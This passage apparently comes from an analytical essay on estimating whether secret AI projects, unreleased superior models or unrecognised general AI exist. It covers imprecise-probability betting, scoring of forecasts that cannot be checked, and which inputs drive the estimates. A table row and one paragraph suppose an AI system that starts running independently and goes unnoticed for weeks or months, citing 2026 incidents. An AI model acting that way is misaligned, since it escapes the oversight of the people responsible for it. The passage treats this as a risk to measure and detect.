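Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so rejecting both makes no sense. Bet A is attractive only to someone who gives the claim less than a 60% chance, and bet B only to someone who gives it more than 40%. If a person's probability is the range from 10% to 80%, most rules for decisions with imprecise probabilities allow them to reject each bet in turn. They could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. But Elga argues that if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise probability, it is also too vague to justify precise betting odds.

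Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The dispute matters less for a published estimate, because publishing a table of assumptions and answers doesn't require anyone to bet on them. A reader who has to make a decision can choose weights for the rows and calculate an average.

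### Scoring an estimate that nobody can check

Forecasters are usually scored by comparing their probabilities with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a secret project exists, Anna scores almost 1 and Clara scores 0.35. If none exists, Anna scores almost 0 and Clara scores 0.17.

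Forecasts about secret projects are hard to score because exposure can prove that a project exists, but nothing can prove that none does. Counting every case without an exposure as "no project" would reward forecasts that are too low. For example, if secret projects exist in 10% of comparable cases and half of them are exposed before the scoring date, a forecast of 5% would score best, although the correct answer is 10%.

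A better question for scoring is whether credible evidence will appear by a fixed date. If an existing project has a 50% chance of exposure in the next two years, Ben should give a 0.55% chance that one will be exposed, and Clara a 21% chance. An exposure would strongly favour Clara's estimate, but two years without one would favour Ben's by a ratio of only 1.25, so it could take a long time to show that Clara was wrong. After those two years, she should lower her estimate from 41% to 26%.

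Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more common events of the same kind. Analysts could forecast how many chip-smuggling rings prosecutors will expose next year, or whether a laboratory will later reveal that it had an unreleased model on a particular date. Repeated failure in these forecasts would be a good reason to distrust their estimate for secret projects, though success would not prove the estimate right.

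### Which inputs matter most

The most influential input depends on the version of the hypothesis:

| Version | Most influential input | Next most influential | Evidence that would narrow the range most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | How much better it must be, and at what | Time from training to release | Test scores and completion dates for internal models |
| Secret project | Prior | d | Inspections of what large data centres run, and tests of detection |
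| Unsupervised system | How often an AI starts running independently | Time until somebody notices | Complete incident logs and a count of every running copy |
| Unrecognised general AI | Definition | Test conditions | Agreement on a definition |

For an unreleased model, raising the threshold from "better in one important field" to "better than people in virtually every field" lowers the estimate from about 99% to perhaps a few per cent. Changing the assumed time before release matters much less. The range produced by the threshold is the easiest to narrow, because companies already have the test scores that would resolve most of the uncertainty.

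The earlier estimate for an unsupervised system that is also ahead of every public model was 1%, assuming one starts running independently every 20 years. Increasing the average time until discovery from two weeks to eight months, about the range of delays in the 2026 incidents, raises that estimate from 0.17% to 1.1%. The rate of one every 20 years is a guess and could be wrong by much more. Complete logs of failed attempts and smaller incidents would provide some basis for estimating it.

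For a secret project, changing one of Ben's original inputs at a time gives the following results:

- Moving the prior from 1% to 50% moves the posterior from 0.1% to 9.1%.
- Moving d from 99% to 30% moves it from 0.11% to 7.2%.
- Moving the chance of a false alarm from zero to 20% moves it from 1.1% to 1.4%.

The prior and d have similar influence on the answer across their full ranges. Once analysts agree on the project's size and on who is looking, the prior matters much more than d, since d for the public then varies only from 15% to 60% at 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspecting what large data centres run would provide the most useful evidence about the prior, but governments are unlikely to allow this at their own secret sites.

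Testing d would be easier. A government could have one team hide a cluster of chips while another team searches for it. If Ben is unsure whether d is 99% or 20%, five such tests would almost settle which is right. His posterior would be about 0.11% if the searchers found all five clusters and about 8.2% if they missed three. A real project might hide better than the test team, so finding the clusters would be weaker evidence about d than missing them.
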